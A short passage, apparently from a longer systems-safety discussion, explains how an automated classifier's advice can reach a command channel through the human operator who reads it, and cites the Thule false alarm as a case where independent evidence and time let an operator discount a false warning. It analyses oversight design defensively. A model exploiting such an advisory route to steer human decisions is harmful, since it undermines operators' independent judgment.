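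The designers could prevent the false warning by removing the advice buffer, but then they would have no reason to run the classifier. As long as the operator sees the classifier's advice, the classifier can influence the command channel through the operator. An operator who receives a false warning needs independent evidence, such as Khrushchev's presence in New York during the Thule alarm, and enough time to consider it.
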